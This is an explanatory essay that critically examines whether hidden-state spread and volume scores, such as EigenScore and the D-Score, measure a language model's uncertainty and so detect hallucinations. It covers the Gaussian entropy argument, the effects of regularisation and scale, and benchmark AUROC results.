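# Why the spread and volume of hidden representations should track a language model's uncertainty

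## What is a hidden-state spread score, and what is it supposed to reveal?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one small piece after another. It sometimes produces fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Many methods for catching them rely on a database to check facts against, a second model to act as judge, or a classifier trained on labelled examples. Hidden-state spread scores need none of these. They treat the lists of numbers that a model computes while processing text as arrows in a space of many dimensions, and measure how far the arrows spread apart. Proponents take a high score as a sign that the model is unsure, and that its answer is therefore more likely to be wrong.

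### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of d numbers, where d usually runs into the thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, a small open model that recurs in this literature, has 32 of them. At each layer the model adds two contributions to every vector, which Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check*, write as a sum:

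H(next layer) = H(this layer) + attention contribution + feed-forward contribution

The attention contribution draws on the token itself and the tokens before it, while the feed-forward contribution works on each position separately. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector the model holds for that token at that layer, so a text of T tokens yields a table of d rows and T columns at every layer.

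After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every possible next token. A program randomly draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the same question can receive different answers on different runs. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. Some methods therefore use it to represent a complete answer.

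### Being wrong and being unsure

These studies define hallucination differently. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) counts a text as hallucinated if it contains at least one false or unsupported claim. It judges answers to general questions against facts about the world and summaries against the document the model received, so a true statement in a summary can count as a hallucination if the document does not contain it. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) uses short trivia questions and treats any answer that differs from the reference answer as a hallucination. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes hedged, irrelevant, self-contradictory and truncated responses. In all three studies, the label comes from outside the model and is based on how a text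 compares with the world, a document or a question.

For spread scores, a model is unsure when its probabilities fall across several answers that conflict in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a medical question about the target of the drug sotorasib. Given the same instructions, a model answers correctly with KRASG12C on some runs and incorrectly with KRASG12D on others. They use the term "confabulations" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and separate these from errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a common misconception. The model will repeat such a misconception on every run, so no measure of disagreement between runs can expose it. A model can also be unsure and right, as it is on the runs where it gives the correct target for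 sotorasib.

Simhi and colleagues sort wrong answers into a grid by how certain the model is and whether its parameters encode the correct answer.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model encodes the correct answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the correct answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Even a spread score that works as intended can flag only the cases in the grid's right-hand column. Simhi and colleagues trace the use of low certainty as a proxy for hallucination to the intuition that missing knowledge leads to low certainty. As the grid shows, that intuition can fail because a model can be uncertain about something it has learned or guess confidently about something it has not.

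### Measuring spread as volume

Two vectors of length 1 drawn from the same point form two sides of a parallelogram. If they are at right angles, the parallelogram is a unit square. As they turn towards each other its area shrinks, reaching zero when they coincide. The area therefore measures how different the two directions are. The same idea extends to any number of vectors. Three form a slanted box with a volume, and n form the n-dimensional equivalent.

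We can compute this volume from the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between every pair of vectors in a set. For two unit vectors, the inner product is the cosine c of the angle between them, so the table has 1 in both diagonal cells and c in the other two. Its determinant is 1 − c², which is the square of the parallelogram's area. For any number of vectors, the determinant of the Gram matrix is the squared volume they enclose.

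| Cosine between the two vectors | Eigenvalues of the Gram matrix | Determinant | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right angles) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 and 0.1 | 0.19 | −1.66 |
| 1 (identical) | 2 and 0 | 0 | minus infinity |

The eigenvalues show how the vectors' total squared length divides among perpendicular directions. If two unit-length vectors have a cosine of 0.9, the direction halfway between them accounts for 1.9 of the total of 2, and the direction at right angles to it accounts for 0.1. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it shrinks as one direction accounts for more of the total. Its logarithm, the log-determinant, is the sum of the eigenvalues' logarithms, and dividing by the number of vectors gives their average. Several of the best-known scores are averages of this kind.

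The log-determinant depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Doubling both vectors in the middle row multiplies the determinant by 16, to 3.04, so two long, nearly parallel vectors can score higher than two short perpendicular ones. The log-determinant is also equally sensitive to proportional changes in small and large eigenvalues. Halving the eigenvalue of 0.1 lowers it by exactly as much as halving the eigenvalue of 1.9, even though 1.9 makes up most of the eigenvalues' sum.

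Other scores measure only the balance between directions, not overall length. The D-Score of Raimondi and colleagues is the number of singular values (the square roots of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues) that lie within a chosen factor of the largest. Effective rank converts the relative sizes of the singular values into a number of directions in use. For the three pairs in the table, it is 2, about 1.6, and 1.

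### Two different sets of vectors

All these formulas accept any set of vectors, and the literature applies them to two quite different sets.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, compare whole answers. They sample ten answers from a model to one question and take the hidden state of each answer's last token at a middle layer. They subtract from each of these vectors the mean of its own coordinates, form the ten-by-ten matrix of inner products, and add 0.001 to each diagonal entry so that the determinant cannot be zero. Their score, called EigenScore, is the average log eigenvalue of this matrix. If all ten answers were identical, nine of the ten eigenvalues would equal 0.001, whose logarithm is about −6.9, and the score would be very low.

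The Hidden Score of Sriramanan and colleagues also averages log eigenvalues, but it uses vectors from a single text, one for each token of the prompt and answer. Yeats and colleagues describe it as the log volume of the shape these vectors form, with a larger volume indicating a "more diffuse" representation. The D-Score also uses one vector per token of a single text.

EigenScore and the Hidden Score have similar formulas but measure different things. EigenScore compares vectors that each represent one complete reply to the same question, so vectors that lie far apart must come from replies that differ in some way. The Hidden Score compares the vectors of tokens within a single response. "The capital of France is Paris" contains six different words, and their vectors point in different directions however certain the model is. A single response also doesn't contain the alternatives that the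 model might have written instead. EigenScore rates the whole group of sampled answers, as Sriramanan and colleagues point out, while the Hidden Score rates one given response.

Even if disagreement among ten answers reveals doubt, variety among the words of one answer may not, so an argument for EigenScore does not automatically support the token-based scores. Raimondi and colleagues therefore give a separate rationale for those scores. They suggest that when a text makes a claim that conflicts with information the model represents, the hidden states may carry traces of the counter-evidence as well as the claim, and that those traces may occupy extra directions. They restrict this to errors that leave some internal trace, and accept that the score will miss errors the model has no means of recognising.

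### Reading texts and grading detectors

Token-based scores usually rely on teacher forcing, which means feeding a finished text through a model to obtain its hidden states, whether or not that model wrote the text. This avoids generating new answers. It also lets researchers score text that no model wrote, or text from a closed system such as GPT-4, by running it through an open model instead. Yeats and colleagues, for example, build their question-and-answer pairs from templates. They argue that the model has no awareness that it did not produce the responses, so its hidden states should be a reasonable stand-in for those of natural hallucinations.

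Hidden states depend only on the tokens and the model's fixed parameters, so the same text gives the same states whoever wrote it. But text from another source may be text the model would almost never produce, and its hidden states may then reflect unfamiliar wording instead of uncertainty about a fact. If a substitute model processes the text, any uncertainty the score picks up is the substitute's, while the error comes from the model that wrote the text, and the two may not have learned the same things.

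Researchers mostly evaluate detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose three hallucinated answers score 5, 4 and 2, and two correct answers score 3 and 1. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means ranking no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means correct answers tend to score higher. Some papers multiply AUROC by 100.

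AUROC needs no cut-off between "suspicious" and "safe", so it is convenient for comparing scores on different scales. However, it is somewhat inflated when researchers choose the layer after seeing the labels. Yeats and colleagues report the highest AUROC across all layers. Raimondi and colleagues report the best-performing layer for each model, but note that a detector in actual use would need a layer fixed beforehand.

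### From spread to error

The case for treating spread as a warning of error consists of four claims, each of which needs the one before it:

1. The score measures how widely the hidden states spread.
2. Wide spread reflects diversity of meaning.
3. Diversity of meaning reflects indecision in the model.
4. Indecision predicts error.

Chen and colleagues argue that when a model is confident, its sampled answers have similar meanings, so their vectors are highly correlated and most eigenvalues are close to zero. When it is indecisive and hallucinating, the answers differ in meaning and more of the eigenvalues become significant. They also give a formal argument that identifies the log-determinant with the entropy of a Gaussian distribution. The informal argument predicts the spread from the model's state, but a detector has to infer the state, which it cannot observe, from the spread. That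 inference is reliable only if nothing other than indecision widens the spread.

Some authors define their spread score as a measure of variety in meaning, which makes it easy to miss that this is an assumption. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) treats the effective rank of a set of answer vectors as the number of distinct meanings among them. Mathematically, effective rank only counts directions. Whether a separate direction corresponds to a separate meaning or just a separate phrasing depends on how the model encodes text. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing as answers but produce different vectors. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, addresses this by grouping sampled answers that share a meaning before measuring how varied they are.

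*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* gives a typical version of the step from diversity to indecision, arguing that a model has no stable underlying belief if it gives incompatible answers to the same factual question. This inference depends heavily on the question being factual and the answers being incompatible. A model asked to name a river may give ten different correct answers without being unsure of anything. The final step, from indecision to error, faces the problem that half the categories of wrong answer in Simhi and colleagues' grid involve high certainty.

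Spread can correlate positively with indecision, and indecision with error, without spread correlating positively with error. If both correlations are 0.5, the correlation between spread and error can lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. A good AUROC doesn't establish that indecision links the two, because AUROC measures only how well spread predicts error and could be just as high if something else connected them.

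On a rival account, the spread comes directly from features of the text, such as its length, topic, rare words, repetition and sentence structure. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that long, diverse or semantically complex texts could raise the D-Score in the same way as a conflict inside the model. They also point out that the score can never exceed the number of tokens, so length affects its range. Even if the rival account is right, the scores could still detect wrong answers. For example, a test set might have equal numbers of arithmetic and geography questions, with a model getting 80 per cent of the arithmetic and 20 per cent of the geography wrong. A score that was higher for every arithmetic question than for any geography question would reach an AUROC of 0.80, even if it did no better than chance within either subject.

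Researchers can test whether the spread comes from the text or from the model's doubt by varying one thing at a time. If it comes from the text, rewording an answer without changing its meaning should change the score, and a sentence should rank similarly in two models even if only one has learned the fact it states. If it comes from doubt, rewording should matter little, and the score should depend on what the model has learned.

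## Is the log-determinant an entropy?

The one formal argument for inferring indecision from spread comes from information theory, where entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty. Chen and colleagues state that the log-determinant of the answers' covariance matrix "represents the differential entropy in the sentence embedding space". If that is right, EigenScore measures uncertainty in an established sense, and the boxes and volumes are only a way to picture it. The claim rests on an exact theorem about Gaussian distributions, but most of the conditions for applying it to ten sampled answers fail to some degree.

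### The entropy of a Gaussian

The Shannon entropy of a set of possible outcomes is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the outcome that occurs. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Differential entropy carries the formula over to continuous quantities by putting a probability density f in place of the probabilities:

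h = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx

Unlike discrete entropy, differential entropy can be negative. A number spread evenly over an interval of width w has density 1/w, so its differential entropy is log w. This is 0 for a width of 1 and −0.69 for a width of one half, and it falls toward minus infinity as the interval shrinks to a single point, which represents complete certainty.

For a Gaussian distribution the integral has a simple answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, a paper on a close relative of EigenScore, set out the calculation. A Gaussian in d dimensions has a mean μ and a covariance matrix C, a d-by-d table that records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Its density is

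f(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) · det(C)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ))

and minus the logarithm of this is

−log f(x) = (d/2) log 2π + ½ log det C + ½ (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

The entropy is the average of the right-hand side over x. The first two terms don't involve x. The expression (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) is the squared distance of x from the mean, counted in standard deviations along each of the distribution's d perpendicular axes. Each axis contributes 1 on average, so the whole expression averages d, and

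h = ½ log det C + (d/2)(log 2π + 1)

The second part depends only on the number of dimensions, so ranking Gaussians in the same space by entropy or by log-determinant gives the same order.

### The remark and the score

Chen and colleagues quote this formula in a passage headed Remark 1 and conclude that EigenScore is a good measure of hallucination. Their score needs an exact definition before we can check the step. Let K be the number of sampled answers, Z the table with one answer vector in each of its K columns and d rows, and J the d-by-d matrix that subtracts from any vector the average of its own coordinates. Then

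G = Zᵀ J Z

E = (1/K) log det(G + αI)

where E is the EigenScore, I is the identity matrix and α, the regulariser, is the 0.001 that Chen and colleagues add to each diagonal entry. They set K to 10, sharpen the model's probabilities with a temperature of 0.5 and let it draw each token only from the five likeliest, which makes word-for-word repeats more common. Their full method also truncates extreme values in the model's second-to-last layer. That layer comes after the one that supplies the answer vectors, so the truncation can affect the score only by changing which answers the model goes on to write.

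Remark 1 uses Σ for the covariance matrix in the Gaussian formula, but the definition of the score uses Σ for G. The covariance matrix is d × d, while G is 10 × 10. The remark goes from one to the other without justifying the step, although a good argument for it exists.

### Ten points in thousands of dimensions

LLaMA-7B, one of the models in Chen and colleagues' experiments, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The hidden states of ten answers span at most nine dimensions around their mean, so at least 4,087 of the 4,096 eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are zero. The determinant is therefore zero, and the Gaussian entropy is minus infinity for every question, whatever the answers say.

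Sampling more answers would not fully solve this problem. The same text always gives the same hidden states, so each possible answer corresponds to exactly one vector. A model's possible vectors are therefore separate points, and a distribution over separate points has no density. Zhouyin and Liu (2021) meet a similar obstacle when they track information through trained networks in *Understanding Neural Networks with Logarithm Determinant Entropy Estimator*, which Chen and colleagues cite for the Gaussian formula. They conclude that a direct estimate of differential entropy there "only returns the bias of estimators". They instead add independent Gaussian noise to every vector, which spreads each point into a small cloud and makes the entropy finite. To keep the noise from dominating, they multiply the covariance matrix C by a factor β, giving the estimate ½ log det(I + βC).

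The regulariser α in EigenScore amounts to the same remedy, and Sylvester's determinant identity shows how. For any matrix A with d rows and K columns,

det(I + AᵀA) = det(I + AAᵀ)

although the matrix on the left is K by K and the one on the right d by d. AᵀA and AAᵀ share their non-zero eigenvalues, and every other eigenvalue of either sum is 1, which leaves the product unchanged. Now write Y = JZ for the answer vectors after the subtraction, so that G = YᵀY. Putting Y/√α in place of A and collecting the factors of α gives

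log det(YYᵀ + αI) = K·E + (d − K) log α

On the left is a d-by-d log-determinant of the kind the Gaussian formula requires. Dividing YYᵀ by K turns the sum into an average, as in a covariance matrix, and the formula then yields

h = (K/2)·E + constant

Here h is the entropy of a Gaussian with covariance YYᵀ/K after independent noise is added to every coordinate. The noise has variance α/K, or α if we leave out the division by K. With the division, its standard deviation for EigenScore is 0.01. The constant depends on d, K and α, which are the same for every question, so EigenScore ranks questions exactly as h does.

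This is the best defence of Remark 1, and it removes the problem of infinities. Zhouyin and Liu connect their estimate to a data compression result, in which the same kind of log-determinant gives the number of bits needed to record a set of vectors within a permitted error. The calculation divides the volume of the blurred cloud by the volume of one small sphere of noise. Read this way, EigenScore grows with the number of positions one could tell apart in the cloud of answers at a resolution of about 0.01 per coordinate.

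A drawback of this defence is that the resolution affects the ranking. Suppose the ten answers to question A come in two exact wordings that are far apart, while the ten answers to question B all differ slightly from one another. Leaving aside the eigenvalue for what the answers share, A might have one eigenvalue of 100 and eight of zero, and B might have nine of 0.05.

| | Sum of log eigenvalues, α = 0.001 | Sum of log eigenvalues, α = 1 |
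|---|---|---|
| Question A | −50.7 | 4.6 |
| Question B | −26.8 | 0.4 |

B scores far higher with the published α, but lower with α = 1. Each direction in which the answers coincide exactly contributes −6.9, so repetition greatly lowers the published score and small variations in wording raise it a lot. Chen and colleagues don't report how the results change when they vary α.

Li and colleagues use a much smaller regulariser. They turn each answer into a vector with a separate sentence-embedding model, scale it to length 1, reduce the number of dimensions and compute the log-determinant of the Gram matrix with 10⁻¹⁰ added to the diagonal. They describe this addition as negligible because it is tiny beside the matrix's largest eigenvalue, but the logarithm gives small eigenvalues as much influence as large ones, and an exact repeat now adds −23.0 to the score. In their experiment on ambiguous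 questions, they place 20 rewordings of each question in a 10-dimensional space, so at least ten of the 20 eigenvalues come entirely from the regulariser. If exactly ten do for every question, every score includes the same −230 and comparisons between questions are unaffected, but they are affected when the number of exact repeats varies from question to question. Li and colleagues report that repeats are rare in their data, which they sample at a temperature of 1. Repeats should be more common at a temperature of 0.5 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose answers are mostly one or two words long, according to Chen and colleagues.

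Another way to avoid infinities is to drop the zero eigenvalues. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) defines entropy only on the r directions in which the data vary, as half the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero eigenvalues plus (r/2)(log 2π + 1). This would behave oddly as a measure of disagreement between answers. As two answers converge, an eigenvalue shrinks and the entropy falls. An eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶ contributes −5.5, but when the answers become identical, it drops out of the sum and its contribution jumps to zero. EigenScore's fixed blur avoids this jump.

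### Which average the score subtracts

Adding the same vector to every answer's representation shifts the distribution without changing its entropy. The covariance matrix also stays the same, because it measures deviations from the average representation. Zhouyin and Liu therefore shift every variable to a mean of zero before they apply their estimate.

The matrix J in EigenScore subtracts the average of each vector's own coordinates, rather than the average vector across answers, so the average answer stays in. This removes only the vector's component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal and leaves the other 4,095 directions unchanged. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore*, an independent implementation in LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty measures, follows the printed formula, including the centring.

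To see what this leaves in the spectrum, let m be the average of the ten vectors in Y and D the table of their deviations from m. Then YYᵀ = DDᵀ + K·mmᵀ, and the matrix determinant lemma, a standard result about adding one direction to a matrix, gives

log det(YYᵀ + αI) = log det(DDᵀ + αI) + log(1 + K·mᵀ(DDᵀ + αI)⁻¹m)

The first term on the right is the log-determinant that a properly centred score would use. The second is an extra term that depends on the length of the average answer vector and on whether it points in a direction in which the answers also vary. For two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. Correct centring would remove the 1.9, which comes from what the vectors share, and leave only the 0.1.

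The second term affects the ranking only because it varies between questions, whose average vectors have different lengths. Suppose the average vector is at right angles to all the deviations and has a squared length of 100. The extra term is then log(1 + 1,000/0.001), or 13.8, which adds 1.38 to the EigenScore. Doubling the squared length adds a further 0.07, about as much as the score would rise if all nine remaining eigenvalues grew by 8 per cent. The distortion is limited because it affects only one eigenvalue in ten, and it would matter most between questions whose answers vary to a similar degree.

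*Semantic Volume* also uses vectors without subtracting their mean, and proves that the result differs from the Gaussian log-determinant by a quantity like the second term above. Li and colleagues treat that quantity as a constant because the mean is fixed, and argue that a constant shift cannot change a detector's decisions. But the mean is fixed only across the samples for one question, and a detector applies the same threshold to many questions, each with its own mean. Their argument also assumes that the number of samples grows without limit, while their experiments use 15 or 20.

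The printed centring is correct if we treat the ten answers as ten variables and the 4,096 coordinates as 4,096 observations of them. The covariance matrix of that data is ten by ten, and computing it involves subtracting each variable's average over its observations, which is what J does. Up to a scale factor, G is then an ordinary covariance matrix estimated from plenty of data. But the corresponding entropy is that of an odd experiment's outcome, in which someone picks a coordinate at random and reads off the ten answers' values there. Chen and colleagues clearly do not intend this, since they give the dimension of the variable as d and place the entropy in the space of sentence embeddings. Because of Sylvester's identity, both interpretations give the same score up to scaling and constants, so we cannot tell from the score which distribution's entropy it represents.

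### Estimating an entropy from ten samples

So far, h has been the entropy of a Gaussian fitted to ten sampled answers. That is not enough for Remark 1, because the model's uncertainty concerns all the answers it could give.

*Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix* (Cai, Liang and Zhou, 2013), which Chen and colleagues also cite, analyses how well the log-determinant of a distribution's covariance matrix can be estimated from a sample in the most favourable case, where the distribution is Gaussian. Even then, the log-determinant of the sample covariance matrix is too low on average, by about 15.7 nats with 101 samples in 50 dimensions. A user can correct this bias, but the remaining random error shrinks to zero only if the number of samples grows much faster than the number of dimensions. When there are more dimensions than samples, the paper shows that no method can estimate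 the log-determinant consistently, even if the covariance matrix is known to be diagonal with equal diagonal entries.

That last case is surprising, because only one number is unknown, the common variance a. The log-determinant is 4,096 × log a. Ten answers provide 9 × 4,096 = 36,864 independent pieces of evidence about a, enough to estimate it to within about 0.7 per cent. The resulting error in log a is multiplied by 4,096, which gives an error of about 30 nats in the log-determinant.

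EigenScore could still be useful despite this theorem, because a detector only has to rank questions. In this example, doubling the variance would change the log-determinant by 2,839 nats, far more than the error of 30. But the ranking works here only because we know that all directions have equal variance, so we can learn about every direction from any one of them. Without some such knowledge, ten answers give no information about the directions outside their span, where EigenScore uses α as the variance.

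Zhouyin and Liu found the same difficulty in practice. They pass data through the tanh function, which flattens large values and so destroys information, and check whether their estimate detects the loss. With 500 samples, the loss becomes harder to detect as the number of dimensions rises, and at 1,000 dimensions the estimate no longer shows it. The loss shows up again when they raise the number of samples towards 2,000. They call their results "discredited when the sample number is less than the feature dimension", and in their own experiments they use 3,000 samples for layers of up to about 1,000 dimensions. Remark 1 takes its formula from their paper, but EigenScore has only ten samples for several thousand dimensions, so their warning applies to it.

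### Distance and doubt

Even without these difficulties, if we knew the covariance of a model's answers exactly, the log-determinant would equal the entropy only if the answers followed a Gaussian distribution. In general it gives an upper bound. *Online Local Learning via Semidefinite Programming* (2014) states that any distribution with covariance matrix C has a differential entropy of at most ½ log det C plus a constant, and that a Gaussian reaches this limit. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic, so its average is the same for every distribution with the Gaussian's mean and covariance. The entropy of any such distribution is therefore the Gaussian's entropy minus the distribution's KL divergence from the Gaussian, and this divergence is never negative.

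When a model is split between two answers, its distribution is far from Gaussian, with two groups separated by a gap. Consider a one-dimensional version in which the model chooses either answer with equal probability, and each answer is a narrow peak with a standard deviation of 0.1 to allow for small differences in wording. If the peaks are at −1 and +1, the total variance is 1.01 and the Gaussian formula gives an entropy of 1.42 nats. If they are at −10 and +10, the variance is 100.01 and the formula gives 3.72 nats. The true entropy is −0.19 nats in both cases, which is the entropy of a single peak, −0.88, plus log 2 for the choice between them.

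| Distribution of answers | Gaussian value (nats) | True entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One peak, standard deviation 0.1 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Two equal peaks at ±1 | 1.42 | −0.19 |
| Two equal peaks at ±10 | 3.72 | −0.19 |
| Peaks at ±10, chosen 95% and 5% of the time | 2.89 | −0.69 |
| One peak, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Moving the peaks ten times further apart raises the Gaussian value by log 10, or 2.30 nats, although the model is exactly as undecided as before. The increase reflects only the greater distance between the two answers. The Gaussian value can also rank two cases in the wrong order. A model that gives one answer 95 per cent of the time and a very different one otherwise has a Gaussian value of 2.89, twice that of a model evenly split between two answers that lie close together, even though the evenly split model has the higher true entropy.

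The sotorasib question from Farquhar and colleagues would be a hard case for this reason. The two competing answers, KRASG12C and KRASG12D, differ by one letter, so their vectors may be close together. One could argue that distance should count, since a model that alternates between unrelated answers may be more confused than one that alternates between similar answers. That may be a reasonable property for a detector to have, but it doesn't follow from the definition of entropy.

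The last row of the table shows a different weakness, which an exact calculation of differential entropy would share. A single answer with looser wording, at a standard deviation of 0.5, has a true entropy of 0.73, higher than the −0.19 of an even choice between two tightly worded answers. Differential entropy adds the variety within each answer to the uncertainty about which answer to give, and the total does not separate the two. Chen and colleagues claim that working with embeddings can effectively solve the problem of different wordings for the same meaning, but that depends on the embeddings placing paraphrases almost on top of each other. The entropy formula does not ensure this, and the small α in EigenScore makes the score sensitive to whatever differences remain.

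The two-peak problem also applies to the blurred Gaussian of the previous defence. If we blurred the model's real distribution of answers with very fine noise, the entropy would be the Shannon entropy of the answer texts plus a constant for the noise, and the distance between points would stop affecting it once they were far enough apart for their noise clouds not to overlap. EigenScore instead blurs a Gaussian with the same covariance as the sampled answers, so the number of groups and the share of answers in each affect the score only through the spread.

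Li and colleagues test how close real answers are to Gaussian. For a Gaussian, the squared distances of points from the mean, measured in standard deviations, follow a known curve. They compare the observed distances with that curve and compute R², a measure of fit whose best value is 1. It exceeds 0.8 for 71.4 per cent of their sets of answers and 90.5 per cent of their sets of reworded questions. They take this as strong support, while acknowledging that the fit is imperfect and that the theory is mainly an aid to interpretation. The support is weaker for EigenScore, because the test uses vectors from a separate sentence-embedding model after a reduction in dimensions, and a few points per question can expose only large departures from the Gaussian shape. More than a quarter of the answer sets do not exceed 0.8, and the summary does not include enough detail to tell whether these are the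 questions on which the model is undecided, where the assumption matters most.

### The effect of scale

Differential entropy depends on the units of measurement. Converting a length from metres to centimetres multiplies its value by 100 and raises its differential entropy by log 100, or 4.6 nats, though the uncertainty is unchanged. In d dimensions, multiplying every coordinate by s adds d·log s to the entropy. Shannon entropy doesn't change when outcomes are relabelled, because their probabilities stay the same.

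EigenScore has a modified form of this problem. Multiplying all ten answer vectors by s multiplies every eigenvalue of G by s², so the score rises by about 2·log s as long as the eigenvalues are much larger than α. Doubling the vectors adds about 1.39. Hidden states have no natural unit, and their lengths change from layer to layer. Models also differ in their typical lengths and in d. We therefore can't tell which of two layers or models is more uncertain from scores of −2 and −1. A threshold that separates good answers from bad at one layer also has no meaning at the next. Chen and colleagues can still compare detection results across layers because AUROC uses only the order of the scores within each layer.

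Rescaling the hidden states can also change how questions are ranked. The regulariser is fixed at 0.001, so at a layer with small hidden states it masks differences that would show at a layer with large ones. The ranking can also change when some directions are stretched more than others. With a true differential entropy it would not, because the determinant covers all d directions and any invertible linear change of coordinates adds the same constant to every distribution. But ten answers span at most ten directions, which differ from question to question, so stretching a few coordinates raises the score for questions whose answers vary along them and barely changes the rest. The ranking therefore depends on the relative sizes at which a model happens to store different features, and Chen and colleagues' plots show that a few of LLaMA-7B's values are far more extreme than the others.

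Li and colleagues avoid differences in length by scaling every vector to length 1. Their proof treats the resulting shift in the log-determinant as another constant, but the shift contains the total variance of the answers, which differs between questions and is part of what an entropy should measure. In the two-peak example, scaling would place the answers near −1 and +1 wherever the peaks had been. This removes the effect of distance because scaling in one dimension preserves only the sign. With thousands of dimensions, scaling also preserves the angles between answers, and the log-determinant then depends on those angles in the same way it had depended on distance.

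## Does a model that is unsure produce more diverse answers?

The informal argument that a model's answers agree more when it is confident than when it is undecided supports EigenScore without the entropy formula. This argument is an instance of self-consistency. The idea predates the spread scores, and a detector can apply it to plain text without looking at hidden states.

### Agreement between samples

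If a model gives answer i probability pᵢ, two independently sampled answers agree with probability Σ pᵢ², which falls as the probability spreads over more answers.

| Model's probabilities | Chance that two samples agree | Chance that all ten agree |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on one answer, 5% on another | 0.905 | 0.60 |
| 50% on each of two answers | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| 10% on each of ten answers | 0.10 | one in a billion |

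An unsure model gives varied answers almost by definition. It is less clear whether a model that lacks the right answer will be unsure, and how much of the variety has causes other than uncertainty.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applies self-consistency to text. According to *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, it checks whether independently sampled answers support or contradict the main one. A fact the model has learned should recur when it answers again, whereas an invented detail is unlikely to. In one version, a separate language model estimates the probability that each of the other samples contradicts each sentence of the main answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar corrected for differences in wording by grouping answers by meaning, which is the basis of semantic entropy.

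Chen and colleagues build on both, but argue that comparing finished texts loses information that the hidden states retain. They instead compute a determinant from those states.

### Determinants as measures of variety

To support that replacement, Chen and colleagues cite determinantal point processes, methods for drawing a varied subset from a larger collection, such as ten photographs that do not all show the same scene. Each item has a vector, and the probability of drawing a subset is proportional to the determinant of the Gram matrix of its items' vectors. The process is about five times as likely to draw a pair of unit vectors at right angles as a pair with a cosine of 0.9.

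Determinantal point processes show that a determinant is a sensible way to measure how much a set of vectors varies, but they give much less support for linking that variation to a model's uncertainty. Someone who sets up such a process wants variety for its own sake and can choose vectors whose distances reflect the differences they care about. EigenScore has to use the vectors a language model produces and infer why they differ.

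The two uses also treat repeats differently. A determinantal point process never draws the same item twice, because a duplicate makes the determinant zero. With EigenScore, duplicates are expected when the model is confident.

### The 2024 test

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, open models from 2022 and 2023, without further tuning. They used four question-answering datasets. CoQA (7,983 questions) and SQuAD (5,928) supply a passage that contains the answer, while Natural Questions (3,610) and TriviaQA (9,960) require the model to answer from memory. They sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.5. In the results below, an answer counts as correct if its cosine similarity to the reference answer, measured with a separate sentence-embedding model, is above 0.9.

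They compared EigenScore with several simpler scores. Perplexity here is the average surprisal of the tokens in one answer, so it needs no extra samples. Lexical similarity is the average word overlap between all pairs of sampled answers. The figures are AUROC multiplied by 100.

| Model and score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, perplexity | 64.1 | 57.5 | 74.0 | 83.6 |
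| LLaMA-7B, lexical similarity | 74.8 | 74.9 | 73.8 | 82.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, EigenScore | 80.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 82.7 |
| LLaMA-13B, perplexity | 63.2 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 84.7 |
| LLaMA-13B, lexical similarity | 74.8 | 77.4 | 74.9 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-13B, EigenScore | 79.5 | 83.8 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| OPT-6.7B, perplexity | 60.9 | 58.4 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| OPT-6.7B, lexical similarity | 71.2 | 72.8 | 71.5 | 78.2 |
| OPT-6.7B, EigenScore | 76.5 | 81.7 | 77.9 | 80.3 |

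For all three models, EigenScore does best on three of the four datasets, and perplexity does slightly better than EigenScore on the fourth, TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues attribute this to TriviaQA's answers being only one or two words long. That makes sense, because the probability of a single-token answer is the model's confidence in it, and ten samples can give only a rough estimate of that probability.

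The results support self-consistency more strongly than the determinant. On CoQA, counting shared words already raises the score for LLaMA-7B from 64.1 to 74.8. EigenScore adds another 5.6 points, but this overstates what the hidden states contribute, because the EigenScore figures include feature clipping, a change to the model that was not made for the lexical similarity figures. The gap is 4.5 points without clipping for either score and 3.8 with clipping for both.

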